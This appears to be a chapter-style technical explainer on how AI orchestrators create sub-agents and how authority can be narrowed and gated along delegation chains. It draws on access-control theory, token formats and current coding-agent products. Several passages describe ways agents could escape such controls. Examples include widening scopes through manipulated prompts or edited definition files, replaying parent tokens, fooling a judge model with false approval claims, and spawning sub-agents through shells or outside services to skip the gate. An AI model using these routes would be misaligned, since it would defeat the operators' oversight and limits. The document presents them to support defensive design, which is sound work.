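In *AgentSpawn*, Costa (2026) proposes creating agents when measurements during a coding task show unexpected complexity. A new agent receives selected parts of its parent's memory. Costa reports completion rates 34 percent higher than for teams with a fixed workflow, but he works for a company that develops such agents, and the result needs independent confirmation.

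### Training an orchestrator to delegate

Developers can use a prompt to tell an orchestrator when to create agents, or they can train it to decide. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys methods that use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An orchestration trace records the whole team's work, including which agents were created, what they communicated and how their results were combined. Zhang uses these traces to distinguish five decisions to train: when to create an agent, which agent to give a task, how agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop.

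Rewarding only the final result makes these decisions hard to learn. If the payment repair succeeds after the coordinator creates two log readers, the result doesn't show whether the second was necessary. Giving every agent the same reward would credit a useless one as much as the one that found the fault. Some methods therefore directly reward aspects of the orchestration, such as the time saved by parallel work, how well the work is split, or how the results are combined. Rewarding parallel work alone would encourage needless agents, so that reward has to be weighed against success and cost.

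Ruan and colleagues write that balance as an objective:

expected success − λ × expected cost.

The factor λ is the drop in the chance of success that the designer will accept to save one unit of cost. If λ is 0.02 per dollar, an agent that costs two dollars is worth creating only if it raises the chance of success by more than four percentage points.

Their own training was simpler. They fine-tuned an orchestrator to imitate recorded expert decisions and report an improvement of 11.51 percent on GAIA. Separately, they had a model study earlier runs and rewrite the orchestrator's prompt to take cost into account. This raised the GAIA result by 3.03 percent and cut the average cost by 18.5 percent. The second method doesn't change the model's weights, so a company could use it with a model it can't train.

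The clearest public example of using reinforcement learning to train a model to coordinate sub-agents is Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to company figures cited by Zhang, Kimi K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and K2.6 up to 300 over 4,000 steps. These figures don't measure how much each additional agent helps. The controlled experiments by Kim and colleagues used at most nine agents, so they can't establish whether a trained orchestrator makes good use of hundreds. OpenAI and Anthropic document parallel agents in their coding products but don't publicly disclose whether they train models to coordinate them.

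Among the 84 works in his collection, which runs to May 2026, Zhang found no explicit reinforcement learning method for deciding when to stop. An orchestrator can still learn this by imitation, since the expert decisions used to train *AOrchestra* include Finish as well as Delegate. But imitation teaches it to stop where the expert stopped, and the training examples may include nothing similar to an unfamiliar fault. The orchestrator could keep creating agents to read logs after the cause is clear, and unless software outside the model sets a limit, only the model's own judgement would end the search.

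## How authority narrows from parent to child

The simplest way for an orchestrator to give a new agent authority is to copy its own, as Lumer and Paul's harness does with its tools. Attenuation, the rule that a child's authority must lie within its parent's, sets only an upper limit, so it permits an exact copy. Whether a tester ends up with less authority than its parent patch writer depends on how the company records that authority and on what calculates the child's share.

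### Full, scoped and conditional delegation

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) models delegation on contract law, in which one party transfers a duty to another. Under full delegation, an agent acts for the delegator without constraints. The coordinator could then do anything the on-call engineer can, which might include changing the checkout page or reading the staff rota. Scoped delegation covers only some of the delegator's actions or resources, such as the payment service's logs and code. Conditional delegation is valid only while a stated condition holds, such as the incident ticket being open.

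A designer can combine a scope with a condition, such as an expiry time. A condition alone does not narrow the authority, so the coordinator could still change the checkout page until the ticket closes. Ibrahim and Li also describe delegation that needs several people's approval, and delegation with a maximum depth K. An agent with K = 0 may not delegate further. In the repair, the coordinator needs K = 2 because it creates a patch writer, which creates a tester. The patch writer needs K = 1, and the tester gets K = 0.

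Ibrahim and Li store these relationships in a graph that software checks at each request. An agent may open a folder only if a chain of delegations links it to a user who may open that folder. The agent must also have an active session in the part of the organisation that the folder belongs to. When the ticket closes, the link no longer counts and the next request fails.

However, both tests apply directly to the child, and neither checks whether the parent had a session in the same area. A tester could therefore open a folder that its parent, the patch writer, cannot open, as long as the engineer may open it. Ibrahim and Li let the policy designer set the rules for narrowing one scope relative to another.

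### Calculating a child's scope

Muruaga makes the comparison with the parent part of the calculation. His model, the Agentic Principal Chain, describes a scope with four lists:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R contains the permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the pairs of actions that may not both occur in one session. Two scopes combine as

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

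The symbol ∩ keeps only what both lists contain, while ∪ keeps everything that either contains. Permissions therefore shrink and prohibitions accumulate. To create a child, software outside the model combines the parent's scope with a standard scope for the child's role:

S(child) = S(parent) ⊓ S(role).

The next table shows this for the patch writer and the tester. The shop uses its standard roles for many services, so those roles include some authority that this repair doesn't need.

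| | R: resources | A: actions | D: data | X: forbidden pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator has | Incident ticket, payment logs, repair branch, test environment, production | Read logs, read code, edit code, add package, run code, release, publish notice | Customer details, source code, artificial card data | Read logs + publish notice |
| Patch writer's role allows | Repair branch, test environment, design documents | Read code, edit code, add package, run code | Source code, artificial card data | Add package + run code |
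| **Patch writer gets** | Repair branch, test environment | Read code, edit code, add package, run code | Source code, artificial card data | Read logs + publish notice; add package + run code |
| Tester's role allows | Repair branch, test environment, staging database | Read code, run code, restart service | Source code, artificial card data, customer details | None |
| **Tester gets** | Repair branch, test environment | Read code, run code | Source code, artificial card data | Read logs + publish notice; add package + run code |

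The patch writer's role includes the design documents, but the coordinator has no access to them, so the patch writer gets none either. The tester loses access to the staging database and the customer details for the same reason. It also inherits both prohibitions. The one on publishing notices has no effect, because the tester could not publish them anyway, but the other stops it from running code once somebody has added an outside package.

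The coordinator must have release permission to create a deployer, even though the harness gives it no release tool. If an attacker found another way to send a release call in the coordinator's name, the coordinator's scope would allow the call.

Listing actions and resources separately can also permit unintended combinations. The coordinator may edit code and may access production, so these lists alone allow it to edit code in production. Muruaga's model lets whoever starts the session add a map that ties each type of action to particular resources. Without such a map, a designer should assume the lists permit every combination.

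### Why reachable damage cannot grow along a chain

Muruaga gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could do. By default, 40 percent of the score reflects how many people or systems would be affected, 40 percent how hard the damage is to undo, and 20 percent how sensitive the data is. In his examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14 and a production database 0.88. Each agent's actions count towards a total that may not exceed the agent's ceiling.

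An agent p can reach a resource r if r is in its scope and the score fits within what is left of its budget:

reach(p) = { r in R(p) : score(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − used(p) }

Muruaga proves that a child can never reach a resource that its parent cannot. The argument takes four steps:

1. The child's resource list is an intersection with the parent's, so it contains nothing that the parent's list lacks.
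2. The child's ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and the child's used amount is at least as large as the parent's. The child therefore has no more budget left than the parent.
3. Take any resource the child can reach. By step 1, it is in the parent's scope. By step 2, its score also fits within the parent's remaining budget. So the parent can reach it too.
4. The same argument applies to the child's own children, and so on down the chain.

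Step 2 works only if the child inherits what its parent has already used. Suppose the coordinator has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.5. The live payment service scores 0.6, so the coordinator can't reach it. The coordinator then creates a deployer with a ceiling of 0.7. If the deployer inherits the 0.5, it has 0.2 left and can't reach the service either. If it starts from zero, it has the full 0.7 and can release a new version, which gives the coordinator access through its child to a service it couldn't reach itself. Creating more deployers would widen the gap, since three starting from zero could use 2.1 between them, more than twice the coordinator's original ceiling.

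Copying the used amount once, when each child starts, doesn't fully solve this. Three deployers that start at 0.5 each have 0.2 left. If all three use it, the total reaches 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is over the coordinator's ceiling of 0.7. Muruaga's theorem still holds for each deployer at the moment of creation, because his proof covers one line of descent and does not add up siblings. Similarly, if the coordinator keeps using its allowance while a child keeps its old figure, the child soon has more left than its parent. A single running total for the whole family avoids both problems. Once the first deployer has used 0.2, the total is 0.7 and its siblings have nothing left.

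The theorem allows a child's reach to equal its parent's. Muruaga's default lowers the ceiling on reach by multiplying it by 0.7 at each step, so a coordinator at 1.0 has children at 0.7, grandchildren at 0.49 and great-grandchildren at 0.34. Because the factor is fixed, it restricts deeper agents regardless of what their work requires. A great-grandchild could not edit a shared team document, which Muruaga scores at 0.40, even if that were its whole task.

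Muruaga also ran 99 constructed chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result, though nobody has yet checked the proofs by machine. A larger limitation is that the theorem covers only what an agent can reach with its own authority. A compromised tester can falsely report a pass, and the deployer, which has much wider authority, may then release a faulty version.

### Carrying the scope in a credential

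In Muruaga's design, a gateway keeps each agent's signed scope and narrows it whenever the agent delegates. This took a median of 0.015 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop. To call services outside the gateway, the tester needs a credential that those services can check themselves.

Most proposals start from OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. An authorization server issues the application a token, which the service holding the account accepts. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, extends OAuth with a token for explicit delegation from a person to an agent. According to Ibrahim and Li, this lets companies keep their existing identity systems. The extension covers delegation from the engineer to the coordinator, but the coordinator's children also need credentials.

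*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) specifies how to exchange one token for another. For example, the patch writer can request a token for its tester from the authorization server. The request includes a token representing the engineer, on whose behalf the tester will act, and another representing the tester. It also states what access the tester needs and where it will use the new token. The server checks the request against its policy and may issue a narrower token, valid for as little as a minute.

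The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With an impersonation token, the test environment cannot tell the tester from the engineer, while a delegation token names both the tester and the engineer. A delegation token can also record earlier agents in nested entries, with the patch writer's entry inside the tester's and the coordinator's inside the patch writer's.

A token can correctly list all three agents and still carry the coordinator's right to release, because the record itself does not narrow authority. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) notes that the earlier entries are only informational when a service decides whether to grant access. Any narrowing comes from the authorization server's policy, which Jones's standard leaves to each organisation. The standard also does not define how to preserve and validate the path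 from one exchange to the next. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do so.

Token exchange also requires contact with the server at every step. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, considers this a good fit for centrally managed systems because one server controls the policy and can withdraw access more easily. However, these requests add delay, since a parent that starts a thousand children needs a thousand new tokens. If the server goes down, delegation stops.

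Macaroons avoid this by letting the holder of a token narrow it without contacting anyone. The holder adds conditions, called caveats, and nobody further down the chain can remove them. The mechanism uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can practically recover the key. The issuer starts with a secret key k, and each new caveat uses the previous code as its key:

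s₀ = HMAC(k, token identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "test environment only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before 03:00")

The patch writer holds s₁. It adds the time limit and gives the tester the list of caveats and s₂, but not s₁. The tester can add a third caveat in the same way, but it cannot drop the time limit, because a token without that caveat needs the code s₁, which the tester cannot work out from s₂. The test environment knows k, so it can recompute the chain and then check that every caveat holds.

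A service that can check a macaroon can also issue one, because both tasks use the same secret key. Asor (2026) raises this as a drawback in *Agent Delegation Chain*. Biscuits, a later format, use public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to create one. Biscuits express their conditions in a variant of Datalog, a logic language, and each service that checks them must run an engine for it.

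Niyikiza, of the company Tenuo, proposes adding offline narrowing to OAuth. His draft limits a token to named tools and to certain argument values. Because the types of constraint are fixed, a service can check without a logic engine that each token in a chain is no broader than the one before. The final holder must also sign with its own key, so a stolen copy of its token is useless by itself. Asor's draft and *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) have a similar purpose. All three are working drafts, not yet standards.

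Creating a narrower token leaves the parent token valid. Neil (2026) pointed this out in a mailing list reply to Niyikiza and asked what stops an agent at the end of the chain from sending a parent token back to an agent higher up. In the repair, the tester could present the coordinator's token to the patch writer and ask for something the patch writer would otherwise refuse. The tester lacks the key to use that token on a tool, so the risk arises only if another agent accepts the token without asking for proof of that key. Jones's standard also leaves the original tokens valid after an exchange.

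Token exchange is probably enough for one shop with five agents and its own authorization server. Offline tokens make more sense when agents create many children quickly or work across several companies. But they are harder to withdraw, because a holder may already have passed narrower copies to agents that the issuer doesn't know about. South suggests limiting how many operations each token permits, so that a token withdrawn late can do less harm.

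### Scopes that software cannot compare

Attenuation requires a way to tell whether one scope lies within another. This is easy for folders, because access to a folder covers everything inside it. Other permissions can overlap without either containing the other. For example, one agent may refund up to €50 to any customer, while another may refund any amount to one named customer. Software can still intersect these permissions and allow refunds of up to €50 to the named customer. It cannot intersect labels such as "support access" and "billing access" unless somebody has specified what each one includes.

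Ibrahim and Li think the ordering of scopes depends on the field of work. They prefer to limit resources rather than actions, because resources often have a structure that software can follow. Niyikiza's fixed constraint types take this approach further, but they rule out conditions that don't fit them. Muruaga would have software refuse a request if it can't establish what authority the agent has.

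Macaroons need no ordering because every caveat must hold, so an additional caveat can only narrow what the token permits. Surapani and colleagues point out that caveats work only if the service checking the token can interpret them. The test environment can check "before 03:00" but not "only for the expiry-date repair".

### Tasks in words and scopes chosen by a model

South proposes that a model translate an engineer's plain-language instruction into a formal policy listing resources and actions, which ordinary software then enforces. Approving the instruction in plain language is convenient, but an engineer who approves "fix the payment errors" may not notice that the policy includes the refund system. Showing the engineer the lists would catch some of these mistakes, provided they are short enough for a tired person to read.

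Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, a system that derives a narrow scope from each part of a natural-language request. They warn that the boundaries between parts can be unclear, and that a manipulated prompt may produce a broader part than the user intended. An attacker who can influence how requests are translated into scopes could therefore gain extra authority without breaking the enforcement.

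Other systems also let a model select the scope. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes one that issues tokens with whichever permissions best match the meaning of the task. Another, CAPMAS, combines this matching with macaroons. The macaroon prevents later agents from widening the grant, but it can't correct a grant that was too wide at the start.

Muruaga's calculation partly solves this problem. A model can propose a scope for the tester, and software then keeps only the permissions that are also in the patch writer's scope and in a role that people wrote in advance. If the proposal includes access to the staging database, the software removes it. The proposal can still be too broad within those limits, for example if it includes permission to read the whole repair branch when one file would be enough.

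It can also ask for too little. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority, because some of its needs become clear only during the work. A tester might discover halfway through that one test requires a second service. The initial scope must leave some room for such discoveries, or the agent must be able to request more authority.

### A right that the parent lacks

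In the case of the expired certificate, the coordinator tries to create a certificate renewer, but the coordinator's scope does not include the certificate store. The intersection therefore removes access to the store from the renewer, which then can't do its job. A company could avoid this by giving the coordinator every right that any incident might require, but a compromised coordinator could then use all of them.

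A better option is to ask someone who has the right to grant the authority. The engineer, or whoever manages certificates, can issue a new grant directly to the renewer. The renewer's authority then comes from that person, not the coordinator, so attenuation still holds. Progent, a system that checks agents' tool calls, makes the same distinction when a policy changes during a task. As Muruaga describes its current version, a solver determines whether each change narrows or expands the policy. Progent applies narrowing changes automatically and requires explicit approval for expansions.

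South recommends sending such requests to the person's own trusted device while the agent waits, which keeps the approval out of a conversation that an attacker may control. When people get too many requests, they start to approve them without reading. Surapani and colleagues observe that frequent requests also lead users to grant broad approvals that the system remembers. They suggest asking the owner again only for high-risk actions such as payments, deletions and deployments.

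In some cases the child never needs to hold the right. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a design in which a separate program, the custodian, keeps the credentials. A user approves an exact description of one operation, and the custodian carries out only that operation. The certificate renewer could prepare the request, the engineer could approve it for one named certificate, and the custodian could install the new certificate. The shop could treat releases the same way, which would remove the right to release from the coordinator's scope. If the engineer instead adds the certificate store to the coordinator's scope, every agent the coordinator creates for the rest of the night may inherit that access.

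## The gate on creating a sub-agent

When the coordinator asks for a certificate renewer, software can calculate which permissions that agent may hold, but whether to create it is a separate decision. In a governed system, the spawn gate, a check outside the model, makes that decision by allowing, narrowing or refusing the request. Without a gate, the parent's model decides alone. Wrongly allowing a sub-agent can do more harm than wrongly allowing a single call, such as a log search, because the sub-agent can make hundreds of calls and perhaps create more agents.

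### What the parent submits

The parent states the task, the type of agent, its tools and data, its budget, when it must end, and whether it may create others. It doesn't state its own name, because the gate reads that from the credential that comes with the request. The patch writer might make these two requests at half past two:

| Field | Request for a tester | Request for a deployer |
|---|---|---|
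| Task | Run the expiry-date tests on the repair branch and report every failure | Release the repair branch and see whether the errors stop |
| Type | Tester | Deployer |
| Tools | Build and run code | Release a version; read the error rate |
| Data | Source code; artificial card data | Production configuration |
| Budget | 10 minutes of running time, 40 tool calls | 10 minutes of running time, 20 tool calls |
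| Lifetime | Until 02:45 | Until 02:45 |
| Right to create others | None | None |

The lifetime is separate from the budget. A tester that waits for a busy server uses no running time, but its credential still stops working at 02:45.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of a task that affect how freely an agent should delegate it, including how serious a failure would be, whether the effects are reversible, and how easy the result is to check. The test run is a good candidate for delegation on all three counts, since it happens in a test environment and anyone can repeat it. A release is also easy to check, but a bad one loses sales within seconds, and rolling it back doesn't recover them.

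### The checks, in order

The gate could use ⊓ to combine scopes, as before, so that the child gets only what the parent's scope, the role and the request all permit.

```
create(request, credential):
    parent = the agent that holds this credential
    if parent has stopped or expired:            refuse
    if a required field is missing:              refuse
    rule = policy(parent's type, requested type)
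    if there is no rule:                         refuse
    if parent has no depth left:                 refuse
    scope = parent's scope ⊓ role's scope ⊓ requested scope
    if scope lacks what the role needs:          refuse
    reserve one place and the budget in a single step
    if the reservation fails:                    refuse
    if the rule requires a person:
        show the person the task and scope, and wait
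        if the answer is no, or parent has stopped:
            cancel the reservation;              refuse
    identity = a new identity for this child only
    write the creation record
    if writing fails:
        cancel the reservation;                  refuse
    issue a credential for this identity, scope and lifetime
    start the child
    tell the parent the child's identity and final scope
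```

"Refuse" here means that the gate records the request with a reason, returns the reason to the parent and starts nothing.

The gate runs its software checks before asking a person for approval, so the engineer isn't interrupted about a request that the gate would refuse anyway. The gate has to count testers and reserve a place for the new one in a single step. If it only counts running testers and the patch writer sends two requests at the same moment, it will count none for either request and pass both. After a person approves, the gate checks the parent again in case it stopped during the wait.

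Each child gets its own identity, so the test environment can tell testers apart and the shop can withdraw one credential without affecting the others. The gate writes each child's record before the child starts, so no child can do damage before there is a record of it. If the record store is down, no child starts.

Narrowing is useful when a request slightly exceeds what is allowed. If the patch writer requests 30 minutes for its tester but has only 18 left, the gate can grant 18. But narrowing can also produce a child that fails halfway because it lacks something it needs. The procedure above therefore refuses the request when the remaining scope is too small for the role, and it reports the final scope so the parent can cancel.

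A policy for the repair might look like this:

```
coordinator may create
    log reader       up to 6 at once
    patch writer     1 at once
    deployer         1 at once, for a version that passed its tests;
                     ask the engineer
    any other type   ask the engineer, who must also set its scope
patch writer may create
    tester           1 at once, 3 in total
log reader, tester and deployer may create
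    nothing
anything not listed
    refuse
```

The request for a tester passes. The policy has a rule for it, and the patch writer has one level of depth left. The requested tools and data are within both the patch writer's scope and the tester's role. No other tester is running, and the patch writer has 18 minutes and 100 tool calls left. The rule doesn't require a person's approval, so the gate creates an identity, writes the record, issues the credential and starts the tester.

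The request for a deployer fails the policy check because no rule lets a patch writer create one. It would also have failed the scope check, because the patch writer has no right to release. The gate replies that patch writers may not create deployers. The patch writer can then return its change to the coordinator, which may request a deployer itself.

The last line under the coordinator handles the certificate renewer. The renewer has no role, so the engineer sets its scope, and the gate uses that scope instead of the parent's.

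### A draft procedure for the internet

*Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a similar procedure. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. The draft is dated 4 September 2026, expires in March 2027 and may change at any time, so companies can't rely on it as a standard.

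In the draft, a trusted component receives the request and checks the child's tools, depth and permitted actions. It then issues an identity that lasts for one session, and signs and stores a record of the creation. The child can begin only after these steps. A child's depth allowance must be at least one lower than its parent's, and an agent whose allowance is 0 can't create others. By default, a child has no right to create agents. If a check fails, the component refuses the request rather than granting narrower permissions.

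The child's actions must be a strict subset of the parent's, so every generation loses at least one action. An agent with four actions could have a child with three, a grandchild with two and a great-grandchild with one, and the chain would end there even without a depth limit. The rule also prevents an agent that can only read logs from creating a second log reader to share a large search. In one place the draft requires the child's tools to be a subset of the parent's, and in another a strict subset. This inconsistency would need to be resolved before anyone could build compatible systems.

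A larger gap is that the parent assigns the child's task only after the trusted component has signed the record. The request contains tools, actions and limits but no task description, so this check can't show whether the child's powers suit its work. Sato also requires the child's compute and time to fit within what the parent has left, but doesn't list that comparison among the steps.

### Registered types and free-form requests

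The policy above relies on registered types, which people describe and review before the incident. A free-form gate instead accepts requests like those in Ruan and colleagues' system, where the orchestrator writes the instruction and chooses the tools for each new agent. The gate can still cap the new agent's permissions by intersecting the request with the parent's scope, but it has no independent description of what the job needs. If the coordinator asks for release permission for a "tester", a gate with a registered tester role would remove that permission, while a free-form gate could rely only on the coordinator's description of what a tester does.

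Registration also has gaps. For example, the gate might approve a log reader with exactly the right tools and logs within its scope, even though its task, "list the customers who bought medicine this week", has nothing to do with the repair.

A register also restricts little if it includes a type that can do almost anything. Claude Code has a general-purpose sub-agent with every tool that sub-agents can use. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a custom type also inherits every available tool if its definition omits the tool list. A creation call that names no type creates a general-purpose agent, and Anthropic notes that this works even when the developer has defined no types.

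Agents must not be able to edit the register either. Claude Code stores custom types as text files, and a user can ask the model to write one. Claude Code detects a new or changed definition within seconds and applies it to the next sub-agent. This is convenient for developers, but an agent that can write to the folder holding these files could widen a type's permissions before requesting it, unless another permission rule blocks the edit. Organisations can distribute managed definitions, which override a project's definitions of the same name. For the repair system, it is safer to keep the register where no agent can write.

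### Why unlimited creation is hard to analyse

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before language models. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a user or program, each column is an object, and each cell lists the subject's rights over that object. Commands check for certain rights and, if they are present, add or remove rights or create or delete subjects and objects.

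Their safety question asks whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it. They proved that no procedure can answer this for every possible set of commands. The proof builds a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape, out of permissions:

1. Each subject stands for one square of the tape. The rights it holds over itself represent the symbol on that square and, if the machine is currently reading it, the machine's state.
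2. A special right from each subject to the next keeps the squares in order.
3. Each instruction of the machine becomes a command that changes these rights.
4. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.
5. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state.

A procedure that could always tell whether this right will appear could also tell whether any program will finish, which Turing had already proved impossible. The argument needs creation to supply the unlimited tape. Without creation, the matrix has finitely many possible states, and a program could in principle check them all. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that the question is decidable, even with creation, if each command makes only one elementary change.

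Sandhu (1988), in *The Schematic Protection Model*, showed that restricting creation can also make the question decidable. Each subject gets a permanent type when it is created, and fixed rules determine which types can create which others and how rights can move between them. Creation must not loop from one type through others back to the first, but a type may create its own type if the rule is attenuating, meaning that the child starts with no more rights than its parent.

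Without loops, each line of descent runs out of new types. Children of the same type and parent can obtain the same kinds of rights, so one child can represent them all in this analysis. A program can therefore build a finite system with every relevant kind of descendant and work out how far each right can spread in it.

The repair policy has this form. The coordinator creates log readers, patch writers and deployers, and the patch writer creates testers. A reviewer can examine all five types before the system goes live. If the designer let a tester create a patch writer to correct a failed test, the two types would form a loop, and Sandhu's result would no longer cover the system.

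The 1976 result concerns arbitrary commands, so some agent systems can still be analysed. With attenuation, for example, we know in advance that no agent the coordinator creates will gain a right the coordinator lacks, however many it creates, as long as no right arrives by another route. Limiting the total number of agents makes the system finite, but checking it may still be impractical. With ten agents, ten resources and five possible rights, the matrix has 500 yes-or-no entries and up to 2⁵⁰⁰ possible states.

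Neither result covers what agents do with the rights they have. Two testers of the same type can obtain the same rights but behave differently, because they work from different contexts. A false test report can still lead to a release. The analysis also assumes that permissions change only through the listed commands, but an agent with a shell may be able to change them in other ways, such as by creating an account or editing a policy file.

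### Fixed rules and a model as judge

Fixed rules give the same answer to the same request, and people can read them in advance. They work well for checking a sub-agent's type, depth and tools, but can't be used to tell whether a search for medicine buyers is part of a payment repair.

A rule can also measure the wrong thing. The framework by Srivastava and colleagues calculates a complexity score before deciding whether to divide a task among agents. The length of the request counts for 15 percent of the score, the number of requirements for 25 percent, and breadth of subject, tools needed and depth of reasoning for 20 percent each. The software estimates these from word counts and keywords. The score is a way to save computation, and the researchers report 23 percent less waste on tasks sent to the wrong design. It would be a poor safety rule, because a request like "Get payments working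 again" would probably score low despite its consequences, since it is short and contains no conjunctions.

A second model could compare the child's task with the engineer's original request and would probably flag the search for medicine buyers. Claude Code's auto mode has a related check. According to Anthropic, a classifier evaluates a sub-agent's tool calls under the main conversation's rules, then reviews its work and final report before the parent receives them.

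The judge can be misled because another model wrote the text it checks, and an attacker may have influenced that model. If the task includes the claim "the engineer has already approved this", the judge may treat it as true. The judge should therefore get the engineer's request and any approvals directly from trusted storage. A parent can also reword a refused request until one version passes, so the gate should count refusals and stop the parent after a few.

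Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes to learn how much authority to delegate. A trained network takes the current situation s and produces a weight λ(s) between 0 and 1, which is higher when the risk is greater. A delegation policy then chooses a sub-agent and its degree of autonomy to minimise

λ(s) × chance of an unsafe decision + (1 − λ(s)) × cost,

while keeping the chance of a safe decision at or above 1 − δ. At an autonomy of 0, the sub-agent only makes recommendations. At 1, it acts without review.

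The first version of the paper contains proofs and a plan for experiments, but no results. The method also assumes that someone has already defined which decisions are safe, which is much of what a gate has to determine. Even a small δ, such as Sun's example of 0.05, adds up over many decisions. If 20 creation decisions each had an independent 5 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe decision would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

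For the repair, fixed rules should set the outer limits, and a model should only be able to refuse a request or send it to the engineer. A mistaken or manipulated model could then delay the repair but couldn't give an agent more authority than the rules allow.

Relying on the new agent itself to object would be risky. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that someone carries out without question. A model complies with most requests that don't trigger a clear safety rule, so in a long chain each agent may pass on a slightly wrong task. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and either challenge them or ask for human verification. The gate can add such a pause even if the new agent doesn't recognise the problem.

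### How current products create sub-agents

Willison (2026) noted on his blog in March that coding agents widely supported sub-agents. These products' settings cover parts of the procedure above, and the details differ between them.

In Claude Code, a main agent can have a list of the sub-agent types it may create. This list has no effect in a sub-agent's definition, so a sub-agent with the creation tool can create any type that other settings don't block, down to a depth limit. If the patch writer were a sub-agent, the list couldn't restrict it to creating testers. Administrators can block a type or disable the creation tool. They can also run their own script before each tool call, including calls by sub-agents. Creating a sub-agent is a tool call, so such a script could probably restrict the patch writer to testers.

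A Claude Code sub-agent can also have tool servers that its parent lacks. A person usually specifies these servers in the definition of the sub-agent's type, so the authority to use them comes from that person, not the parent. But the parent still decides when to create the sub-agent and what to ask of it, so a manipulated parent could use those tools indirectly.

OpenAI's Agents API, a service for building agents on the company's models, leaves sub-agents off until a developer enables them. By default, up to six can then run at once, not counting the coordinator. Sub-agents inherit the configured tool servers and the credentials for them, and share the coordinator's files. OpenAI's guide describes no way to give one sub-agent fewer of these tools than another, so a designer who wants to keep customers' logs away from a sub-agent that researches the web would probably need separate sessions.

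Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, enables sub-agents by default and has three built-in types: a general one, a worker that makes changes and an explorer that mainly reads. Users can define others, such as a reviewer with read-only access. Sub-agents inherit the parent's sandbox policy. If a sub-agent's action needs approval and nobody is there to give it, the action fails and the parent receives the error.

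| Product | Types | What a child inherits | Number and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Built-in and custom; general-purpose if the call names none | Available tools, unless its definition restricts them | Children may create children, down to a depth limit |
| OpenAI Agents API | None listed in the guide | Tool servers, credentials, web search settings and shared files | 6 at once by default; no depth limit listed |
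| Codex | Three built-in, plus custom | Sandbox policy and any settings its definition omits | Adjustable limit on open agents; no depth setting listed |

In both Claude Code and Codex, a looser setting for the parent can override a stricter one for the child. If a user turns off permission prompts in the main Claude Code session, its sub-agents run without them too, whatever their definitions specify. Codex reapplies the parent's current sandbox and approval choices when it creates a child, even if the child's file has other defaults. An engineer who loosens a session's settings to save time may therefore loosen them for every agent the session creates.

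A limit on how many agents run at once doesn't limit how many a session creates. If six agents run at a time and each finishes in a minute, the session can create 360 in an hour. A limit on one agent's steps isn't always final either. When a Claude Code sub-agent reaches its maximum number of turns, the parent receives a partial result and can resume the sub-agent. A strict gate would treat resuming it as a new request.

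These rules also change between versions. According to an older edition of Anthropic's guide, sub-agents couldn't create other sub-agents, but now they can. An example configuration in an earlier edition of OpenAI's Codex guide set the maximum depth to 1, a setting that the newer list omits. An update may change the policy of a company that relies on a product's default, so the company should set its own limits and test them after each update.

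### Sub-agents created without the gate

A sub-agent is unauthorised if it runs without a valid decision to allow it. It may have started without a request, or it may still be running after its lifetime has ended. This can happen without hostile instructions. For example, the patch writer might start a second agent from its shell because that is a quick way to search a large codebase.

Any tool that can run programs may offer a way around the gate. An agent could start a program that calls a model, schedule one for later, or send the work to an outside service that uses agents. The harness records one permitted command or web request, as it does when the program in Lumer and Paul's system starts thousands of agents. Removing an agent's creation tool therefore blocks only one way of creating sub-agents.

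Inspecting commands helps to a limited extent. When Claude Code confines a sub-agent to its own copy of a code repository, it checks the sub-agent's commands before they run. It refuses a Bash command unless it can tell from the text that any use of git, the version-control program, would stay inside that copy. But for commands in PowerShell, another command shell, it checks only the folder they run in. A gate that depends on recognising every command that might start an agent is likely to miss some.

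It's more reliable to control what an agent needs in order to run. In the repair system, all model calls could go through one gateway that accepts only identities issued by the spawn gate. The sandbox would block other routes to model providers, and the operating system would limit the number of processes and end them when the agent's credential expires. The shop could then compare the gateway's calls with the creation records and investigate any mismatch. A small model running inside the sandbox would avoid the gateway, so the shop also needs to restrict downloads, memory and processor time. Even then, the gateway couldn't distinguish a program using the patch writer's identity from the patch writer itself, though the program would have no more authority than the patch writer.

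A mistake in the settings can also disable a check without stopping the agents it was meant to control. Anthropic warns that on macOS and Linux a checking script blocks nothing if its file isn't executable. If a project's sub-agent definition includes its own checks, the sub-agent runs without them until the user marks the folder as trusted. Claude Code also ignores a misspelled setting without reporting an error, so a list of forbidden tools under the wrong name has no effect. The shop should regularly submit a request that the gate ought to refuse, such as a tester's request for a deployer, and confirm that no agent starts.

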